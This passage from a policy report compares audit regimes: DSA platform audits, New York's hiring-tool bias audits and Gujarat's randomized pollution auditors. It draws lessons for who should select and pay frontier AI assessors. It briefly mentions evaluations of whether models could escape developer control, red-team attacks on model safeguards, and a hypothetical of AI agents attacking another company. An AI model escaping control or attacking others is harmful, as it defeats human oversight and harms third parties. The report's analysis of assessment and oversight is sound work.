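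NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) links evaluators' weak position to the lack of uniform rules. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI companies, has helped develop a scale that could make the differences between audits easier to see. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If customers and journalists used the scale, a developer couldn't easily present a six-week review as equivalent to permanent access. The developer could still choose the lowest level or hire an assessor that doesn't use the scale.

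Governments have more power to prevent this. Nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing Finland's foreign ministry. The statement doesn't oblige any developer to accept an evaluator's terms, but the countries behind it can pass laws and are large customers. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries and California, which is considering compulsory embedding, could combine their economic influence to win over the largest developers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has its own.

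## What happened when other laws let audited firms choose their auditors?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and New York City's Local Law 144 each created a market for technology audits and let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. Nearly every platform under the DSA's audit duty bought an audit, and most received at least one negative finding, though the auditors avoided the hardest questions. In New York, few employers published an audit, probably because they could decide whether the law applied to them.

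### The DSA's rules for auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to "very large" online platforms and search engines, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services by name, so companies like Meta or TikTok can't decide for themselves that they are exempt.

Article 37 requires a designated service to have an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor checks whether the service meets its duties under the act. These range from specific duties, such as telling users promptly why their posts were removed, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to children, elections or fundamental rights.

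Article 37 gives auditors stronger rights than the Illinois act will. The platform has to give them access to its premises and all relevant data, answer their questions, and refrain from unduly influencing the audit. It must publish the report and may redact confidential details, but the Commission gets the complete version. If the platform rejects a recommendation, it has to explain why in a public document.

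The independence rules, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, are also stricter. Contingent fees are illegal, and nobody may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. An auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. These rules still seem to let a firm earn, say, €2 million from an audit and €20 million from unrelated tax advice to the same company, unless the general ban on conflicts of interest prevents it.

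There is a maximum term for auditors but no minimum. A platform can change auditors after a single year without giving a reason.

### Accounting firms got most of the work

Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). X, which hired FTI Consulting, was the only social media platform to choose a firm other than these three. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat.

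Demand for audits has not fallen since then. By the second round, in late 2025, 25 services had to be audited, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers reports from 23 of them. The other two, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025, perhaps because their first reports weren't due yet.

Article 37 requires auditors to have technical competence, but also proven expertise in risk management, and objectivity based in particular on adherence to professional codes or standards. Like the Illinois act's reference to auditing standards, these last two requirements favor large accounting firms over small groups of specialists, even those that know far more about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

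### Most platforms failed something

Van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), in *From regulation to reality*, counted negative overall results in 18 of the 19 first-round reports. All three work for KPMG. The firm's later benchmark gives 84%, or 16 of 19, possibly because it treats reports without an overall conclusion differently. It compares the two rounds as follows:

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
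|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Negative result overall | 84% | 83% |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall results sound worse than they are, because failing a few obligations out of dozens can make the whole report negative. The 2025 audit report on Google Play, published by Google (2025), has separate labels for partial compliance ("negative – except for") and outright non-compliance. The figures for individual obligations, however, make compliance look slightly better than it was. They add up to 100% without the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so KPMG apparently left those out.

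Even so, the auditors reported failures by the companies paying them, and they rarely lost clients for it. Almost all of the first 19 reports were negative overall, but Albert found that only two services, X and AliExpress, changed auditors for the second round.

But the share of negative conclusions varied widely by duty. In 2025 platforms had the most trouble with the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform has decided and how they can appeal. KPMG found negative conclusions on it in 43% of reports. For the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, the figure was between 5% and 9%, and the auditors reached no conclusion in another 17% or 18% of cases.

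Platforms may be better at assessing risks than at sending notices, but a difference that large would be surprising.

A gap that wide more likely reflects what auditors can prove. They can sample notices and count the late ones, but they have no agreed way to show that a platform underestimated its effect on an election.

### What the auditors left out

Holznagel (2025), *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reviewed most of the first-round reports and found them unambitious. For example, EY's contract with Meta excluded "opinions of legal interpretation". The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Facebook that one of its definitions was inadequate. So Facebook wrote part of the standard for its own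 audit, much as an Illinois developer will when it writes its own framework.

EY also stated in its YouTube report that it expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. This is a major omission, because the law is partly meant to deal with harmful recommender systems. KPMG later found that no platform got a negative conclusion on recommender systems in 2025, but that finding concerns narrower duties, such as disclosing the main factors behind recommendations and offering a feed that isn't based on profiling.

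Lack of access doesn't seem to explain these omissions, since EY reported that Meta had "cooperated fully" with its requests about matters under investigation. An auditor's right to all relevant data doesn't help much if the auditor has agreed not to ask the difficult questions.

The Commission's detailed rules are a better explanation. According to Holznagel, the rules have platforms send auditors the platforms' own benchmarks, and they require tests of algorithms only when the auditor has "reasonable doubts". He argues that auditors should still interpret the law themselves, and that plenty of public evidence gave them grounds for doubt about recommender systems. He is probably right, but a cautious auditor could defend the less demanding reading of the rules.

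Without common standards, auditors also reached the same verdict using different tests. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors assessed eight platforms' compliance with the rules on influencer marketing. All eight passed, although the auditors interpreted the rules differently and some checked compliance much more rigorously than others.

The most controversial omissions concerned duties the Commission was already investigating. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six for TikTok. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects the auditors were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

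The point about unseen evidence is reasonable, but an auditor could still report what its own evidence showed and note the uncertainty. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that explicitly allows auditors to skip a duty because of an investigation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) called independent audits "an important tool" of supervision. Yet according to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice of skipping duties under investigation by December 2025.

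### X replaces a critical auditor

FTI ignored the industry's advice. It gave X negative conclusions on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, even though the Commission was investigating both. No other auditor gave any platform a negative conclusion on these duties in the first round.

FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but never provided it. FTI also questioned a policy under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected X to consider that leaving the posts up might also create risk.

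X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second round. BDO reached no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating, as the industry group had advised. KPMG found that X received no negative conclusion on any individual obligation that year, though BDO's report was negative overall because of the number of open investigations.

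X may have had other reasons for replacing FTI, such as price, and one case can't prove much. But FTI had legal access, reached a critical conclusion and got it published, and X could still replace it without breaking any rule. A minimum term of three years, for example, would at least have kept FTI in place long enough to check whether X had improved.

Pornhub is a counterexample, because it evidently kept an auditor that had failed it on a sensitive subject. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the latest round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that users would move to less safe sites and that the checks could endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but only the Commission can make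 a platform act, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

### The 2026 reports

Scott and Jahangir wrote about the 2026 reports on 1 December, before companies had published all of them. The main change they found is that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. This should make it easier for auditors to defend their findings to an angry client. An auditor that thinks a platform's age checks are too weak can now cite those guidelines rather than its own opinion.

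Such guidelines don't exist for every new risk. In its latest assessment, X acknowledges that AI features make it cheaper to produce fake intimate images. But it mostly discusses images made elsewhere and posted on X, even though it is under investigation over images generated by its own chatbot, Grok. An auditor that checks only whether X followed a documented process could approve an assessment like this.

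The Commission still uses outside audits. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to fix some of its violations, on condition that an independent auditor checks the work, according to Fakti.bg's *EC* (2026). The Commission will then make its own final assessment, so a lenient auditor would take a bigger risk than in a routine annual audit.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, such as a program that scores CVs. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results.

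The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool recommends 30 of 100 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular score. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, but it would be giving rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Employers with bad results therefore have a good reason not to publish them.

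Employers can also easily avoid the audit. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human judgment. An employer can decide, without telling anyone, that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several and that it therefore doesn't need an audit.

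For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices telling applicants about the tool from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

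A year of unlawful use could bring more than $500,000 in fines, because each day counts as a separate violation, at $500 for the first and up to $1,500 for each later one. The main problem is that an employer that can declare itself exempt has little reason to fear these fines. Declaring itself exempt is an outside option that costs almost nothing, so even the only auditor in the city couldn't charge it much.

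Impact ratios were above 0.8 in nearly all the published audits. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with worse results could also have avoided publishing them by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't apply. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the unpublished ones.

### Access and enforcement in New York

Auditors in New York have much weaker rights than auditors under the DSA. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the New York rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The rules also let an audit leave out certain historical data, such as particular time periods, if it discloses the choice. Because auditors have no firm right to the data, they have to negotiate for it with the client that pays them.

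Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. They reported that auditors had trouble getting data and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They also blamed industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of the tools that the law covers.

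The law did create business for some firms. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their company, Eticas.ai, built to help employers comply. The problems they list include the reliability of the data. Their product also shows how standardized the required tests are. If software can do much of the work, employers can easily compare prices, and a more thorough auditor will struggle to charge extra.

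The city did little to find employers that skipped a required audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

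Relying on complaints makes little sense here. Applicants are the people most likely to complain, but they rarely know that software has scored them, especially if the employer posts no notice.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

The Illinois act is closer to the DSA than to Local Law 144 in how it determines who has to buy an audit. It sets numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue, and a company like OpenAI or Google could hardly claim to fall below them, so the audits will probably happen.

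The EU Code of Practice is more like New York's law, because signatories judge for themselves whether a model is exempt and the public can't check. But signatories answer to the AI Office for that judgment, while a New York employer doesn't have to justify its decision to anyone.

The DSA also creates more buyers, with 28 designated services compared with about eight frontier developers that are likely to need assessors. Losing X probably did little damage to FTI, a large consultancy. The DSA's experience may therefore understate the pressure on small specialist firms that depend on one or two developers. Field experiments in which someone other than the audited firm assigns the auditor are better evidence of how much that pressure matters.

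Standards for frontier AI are less mature than those for most DSA duties. DSA auditors were most timid on questions such as whether a platform endangers elections. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is closer to that kind of question than to whether a platform sends its notices on time. An Illinois auditor can avoid such questions entirely by checking only whether the developer followed its framework.

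Frontier models are also much more secret than Facebook. Anyone can open Facebook and try the feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaign groups did so and complained that Facebook doesn't save the setting, a problem that EY hadn't raised. Nobody outside the company can check an audit of an unreleased model in this way, so a weak audit is harder to expose.

Both laws mainly produced auditors who check compliance, so the laws are weaker evidence about evaluators like METR. A technically respected evaluator might be harder to replace than FTI was.

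OpenAI will soon have to choose and pay an auditor under the DSA too. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply from January 2027 (National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). OpenAI will have to assess risks such as harm to minors and to users' mental health, and the auditor will check its work.

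## What changes when someone else selects or pays the assessor?

Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat became far more honest when the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them, and the worst polluters then cut their pollution. The new system also included surprise checks on the auditors, which may have mattered as much as who hired them. For frontier AI, a regulator, a common fund or a government could choose the assessor, pay it, or both. Any of these changes would weaken the developer's influence over assessors, but the developer would still control access to its models unless a law gave assessors a right of access.

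### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court made heavily polluting factories submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory chose and paid the firm, but the state certified auditors and could strike off any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

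Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions, put a random half of them under new rules for two years, and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
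- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

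Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, and the new rules reduced this to about 5%. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them.

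About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. The difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, though they had good evidence that those readings were genuine.

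The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions and many of them were still over the limit afterward. These factories risked the heaviest penalties if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over. An honest AI audit may likewise change little if the developer faces only a small penalty for what the auditor finds.

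### Which part made the difference?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. They added the accuracy bonus a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped at that point. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't randomize its timing. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules soon after a college checked their work elsewhere.

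Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked its readings. Without random assignment, auditors would want a reputation for leniency so that factories would hire them again, even with backchecks. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to invent them. The argument is convincing, but the experiment didn't test whether the parts depend on each other.

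Gujarat adopted only part of the package, so the 80% figure may not apply to the system it uses. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, which came in 2015. The state then introduced random assignment and fixed fees. By 2019 it had not started the on-site backchecks, and officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves instead. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but continued to let factories certify their own compliance.

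The old Gujarat system had certified auditors, a limit on repeat audits and severe penalties, but it still produced false reports. A government that licensed AI assessors but let developers choose and pay them might get similar results if nobody checked the assessors' work.

Backchecks could be easier for AI than for factories in one respect: a factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested and let a second team rerun some of the tests. The second team would need the same access as the first, and would have to allow for the model giving different answers to the same question. There would often be no standard as clear as a legal limit on particles, so the two teams might agree on the results but disagree about whether they were acceptable.

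Gujarat's auditors were also easier to replace than frontier AI evaluators. At least 34 firms audited the factories in the study each year, and few had a reputation comparable to METR's. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in markets with few firms may have more reason to protect their reputation, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reports reliable without supervision. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive, as it would be at OpenAI or Anthropic.

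### Who chooses, and who pays?

Gujarat's experiment moved both the choice and the payment away from the factory, but a law can move them separately. The main alternatives leave the assessor depending on different people for its next job:

| Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Example | Who decides on the next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The assessed company | Some UK reviews of financial firms | Regulator |
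| Common fund | AI companies jointly | Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | The fund's managers |
| Government | Taxpayers | The EU AI Office's evaluation contracts | Government |

### The regulator chooses and the company pays

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a review of a financial firm it has concerns about by an outside reviewer, whom the law calls a "skilled person". Either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the FCA always sets the scope and the firm always pays. A firm that makes the appointment may pick a supplier from the FCA's panel or propose another for approval, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*. It therefore keeps some choice, much like a developer choosing among licensed assessors. The firm loses that choice only when the FCA makes the appointment.

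The FCA uses these reviews for particular concerns rather than as a yearly check on every firm. FCA figures show that it commissioned eight in the first quarter of the 2026/27 financial year, three of them about financial crime. An AI regulator could do the same after an incident, for example by appointing investigators when a developer's agents attack another company. If a regulator had done this after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could not have decided who investigated it or which dates they could study.

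A company that can't choose its reviewer could pay more. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request, covers three reviews of insurance businesses completed in 2025/26. The one the FCA contracted cost about £258,000, while the two contracted by firms cost an average of £183,000. Three reviews are too few to generalize from, especially since their scope may have differed. But a regulator that doesn't pay the bill has less reason to bargain over it, and a company that must use a particular reviewer can't threaten to hire a cheaper one.

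Gujarat dealt with this problem by fixing the fee, so factories couldn't push the price below the cost of the work and auditors couldn't demand more from factories that couldn't replace them. A single fee would not suit frontier AI, because a short benchmark test costs far less than a long study of biological risk. A regulator could instead set daily rates and approve the number of days in advance.

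Under this design the regulator has the most bargaining power. The developer can no longer replace the assessor, so the assessor can stand up to it, but the assessor has a reason to please the regulator. This is an improvement if the regulator wants to know the truth, but less of one if, for example, the regulator has publicly declared a model safe and now wants an assessor to agree.

### A common fund

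Koivula and Tlaie want frontier AI companies to pay into an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors. They model it partly on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of an association that business owners founded after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors, and move them to a different company after a fixed period.

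Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Using the leading companies' total capital spending in 2025, they estimate this would be $10 million to $50 million per company. Eight companies would contribute $80 million to $400 million a year, far more than the handful of Illinois audits is likely to cost. But a developer that rents most of its computing power from a cloud company would contribute too little, because it has little capital spending of its own. Total spending on training and running models would be a fairer basis.

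The fund would keep an assessor from losing its income after a critical report, because the developer it criticized would not control its next contract. But the companies might try to influence the fund instead. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. If contributions stayed voluntary, a large company could threaten to leave whenever the fund picked an assessor it disliked. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, and an independent board would make it harder for companies to influence the fund in less obvious ways.

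Funding alone would not give an assessor access to a developer's models. METR takes no fees from developers, yet its investigators still felt pressure to avoid anything that might discourage future invitations. Koivula and Tlaie recognize that assessors need sufficient access, and they want a protected channel for reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. A private fund could impose such sanctions only on companies that had agreed to them. So under a voluntary fund, the fund's managers would control the assessor's income, but the developer would still control access. A law could combine the fund with an enforceable right to test models, which would leave the developer with much less bargaining power.

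### The government chooses and pays

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models, alone or with experts it appoints, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model and fine a provider that refuses, so its experts don't have to offer favorable treatment in return for access. But the Commission doesn't have to test every new model.

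The AI Office offered €9.08 million across six contracts for outside help with this work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four cover the risks that the Code of Practice specifies, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI, and the sixth pays for software to test AI agents.

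FAR.AI leads the group that won the three-year CBRN contract. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, and the subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI will also do some of the manipulation testing as a subcontractor, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group, which had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, won the sociotechnical work.

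FAR.AI's announcement doesn't state the price of its contract. Divided equally, the €9.08 million would give each of the six about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years. That would pay for a small team, but six organizations have to share the part that goes to FAR.AI's group. Similarly, the UK's AI Security Institute awarded a £2.3 million contract in October 2024 to administer a fund for external evaluations, according to the procurement notice on Contracts Finder (2025).

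Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, contractors will model risks, build new tests, attack models' safeguards when the AI Office asks, and brief it on new dangers. The new tests will be private to the Commission, which stops developers from training on them but also weakens the contractor's bargaining position. An evaluator is harder to replace when only it has its tests, and here the Commission will have them too.

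This arrangement gives the government more power over both the developer and the assessor than the other two do. But the contractors still need developers for other work. SecureBio helped test GPT-5 and does narrow reviews for Anthropic, which can stop it from publishing them. If the AI Office asked it to examine an Anthropic model, SecureBio might worry about losing those reviews. The AI Office could ban its contractors from working for developers, but it would have fewer experts to choose from.

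### The American case for compulsory government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers can help developers but can't replace the government, because they lack the capacity and security clearances. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before first releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans.

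The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with one possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. This would give the NSA much more leverage than any private assessor has had, because the developer could not hire a different reviewer or ignore the result.

The reviews would check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They might not cover whether a model could escape its developer's control, which is METR's specialty. METR would still have to negotiate with developers for most of what it needs. Gottheimer said the bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

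Current federal policy relies on voluntary participation by developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers can offer the government early access to a model for up to 30 days. The order says the framework doesn't authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is similarly limited. It evaluates models and pays outsiders such as SecureBio (2026) to develop tests, but it can't force a developer to cooperate. In June, FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that Congress had not formally authorized the center. The draft would have authorized it and allowed it $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029, with each year's amount roughly ten times the entire AI Office tender. Congress would still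 have had to approve the money.

The draft's sponsors have since split it into several bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on licensed private assessors instead of NSA reviews for the largest developers. It had not yet had a committee hearing when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on the package in September.

### Are there enough experts?

Random assignment can't do much if only one team can do the work. It could even do harm by sending a team that specializes in software agents to assess biological risk. Assigning assessors within their field would avoid this mismatch. Gujarat's rules did something similar by reserving the most polluting factories for engineering colleges and leaving the others to private firms.

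Better terms may also attract more assessors. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors wanted to take part than the researchers needed, probably because the fee was good. A guaranteed income might persuade more people to start AI evaluation firms, though training a specialist in biological weapons takes years.

Until then, the few qualified teams would have a lot of leverage with any buyer. If a law required a biological test before every release and only SecureBio could do it, a common fund would need SecureBio as badly as a developer would, so SecureBio could insist on the right to publish. It would have less leverage under Article 92, because the Commission can choose when to evaluate a model and could wait for another team. Gottheimer's argument about capacity also applies to governments, since the AI Office and CAISI have both had to hire outsiders.

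### Who can be trusted with the model?

Developers have a serious objection to assessors they didn't choose: each additional person with access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model, and the developer can't rely on its own judgment of that person. To reduce this risk, assessors could be government staff with security clearances. They could also work on the developer's premises, or use the secure test environments and encrypted analysis that Koivula and Tlaie suggest.

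The law also has to specify who rules on security objections. If the developer can reject any individual as a security risk, it regains much of its power to choose the assessor. Instead, the developer could submit objections in writing and the regulator could rule on them within, say, five days. The developer could still keep out someone with a record of leaking, but couldn't reject someone just because their last report was critical.

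The NSA's staff have security clearances, so they may be able to examine information that a private evaluator can't, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to tell the public much of what it finds. A bill could require it to release at least its overall conclusion.

### Would assessments delay releases?

Amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter, argues that a shortage of AI assessors could have the same effect as a ban, especially on small companies that run out of money while they wait. It compares this to a country where only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and an engineer never learns why a design failed. It calls for assessors' waiting times to be public and for developers to receive written reasons for a rejection. Both measures would be useful whether the developer or someone else chose the assessor.

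The newsletter also suggests considering whether a developer should be able to take valid evidence from one assessor to another. This would save time but make it easier for the developer to replace a critical assessor. A regulator could avoid that by allowing transfers only to assessors it had assigned.

Gottheimer's bill deals with delay by letting a developer release its model if the government misses the review deadline, so an understaffed agency could end up approving models by default. If three developers submitted models on the same day and one team needed 30 days for each, the team would finish the third review on day 90. The deadline, even with the extension, would be day 60, so the third developer could release its model before the review was finished.

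A deadline like this protects developers from an agency that does nothing, but it gives them a reason to hope the agency stays small. They might also gain from supplying information slowly, unless the clock started only when the agency had everything it needed. Congress could let the agency hire outside evaluators when several models arrived together, which would put those evaluators in a strong position to negotiate their fees.

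Reviews under Article 92 don't have to delay a release, because the Commission can test a model that is already on sale. This makes them less costly for developers, but a dangerous model could be in use for months before anyone acted on the findings.

### Political pressure

A government may want an assessor to be lenient toward a company it sees as a national champion, or harsh toward one whose executives have criticized it. It also has little reason to check whether a model secretly favors the government. A private fund is better protected from these government interests but more exposed to pressure from the companies that pay into it.

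Gujarat's software partly solves this by assigning auditors to factories automatically, so officials can't pick a friendly auditor for a favored factory. An AI regulator could likewise assign assessors automatically from a list of qualified teams in each field, and publish both the list and the method. Officials could still influence who got onto the list, what the test covered and what happened after a bad result. Publishing the assessor's conclusions would make such interference easier to notice.

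Legal protection for the testing agency would also help. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI. A center established by Congress in law, with several years of funding, could more easily resist a cabinet secretary or president who disliked its findings.

### Depending on one public payer

An assessor that earns 80% of its income from the government isn't independent of the government. If officials cut its fee or cancel its contract, it may be unable to replace the income. A single public buyer can also push prices too low to cover the cost of proper assessment. In Gujarat, many auditors apparently stopped measuring pollution when their fees didn't cover the cost of measuring it.

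Public money is already tight in Europe, and donors are paying for part of the AI Office's work through the grant to FAR.AI that Founders Pledge described. This makes FAR.AI less dependent on the AI Office, but donors can lose interest and have no legal duty to fund what public money doesn't cover.

Governments could reduce the dependence by publishing a fee schedule based on the actual cost of the work and by signing multi-year contracts. Assessors could also spread their work among several public clients. SecureBio has contracts with both the AI Office and CAISI, so it could survive losing one more easily than a firm that worked for only one agency. But both agencies could still decide that they no longer wanted its assessments.
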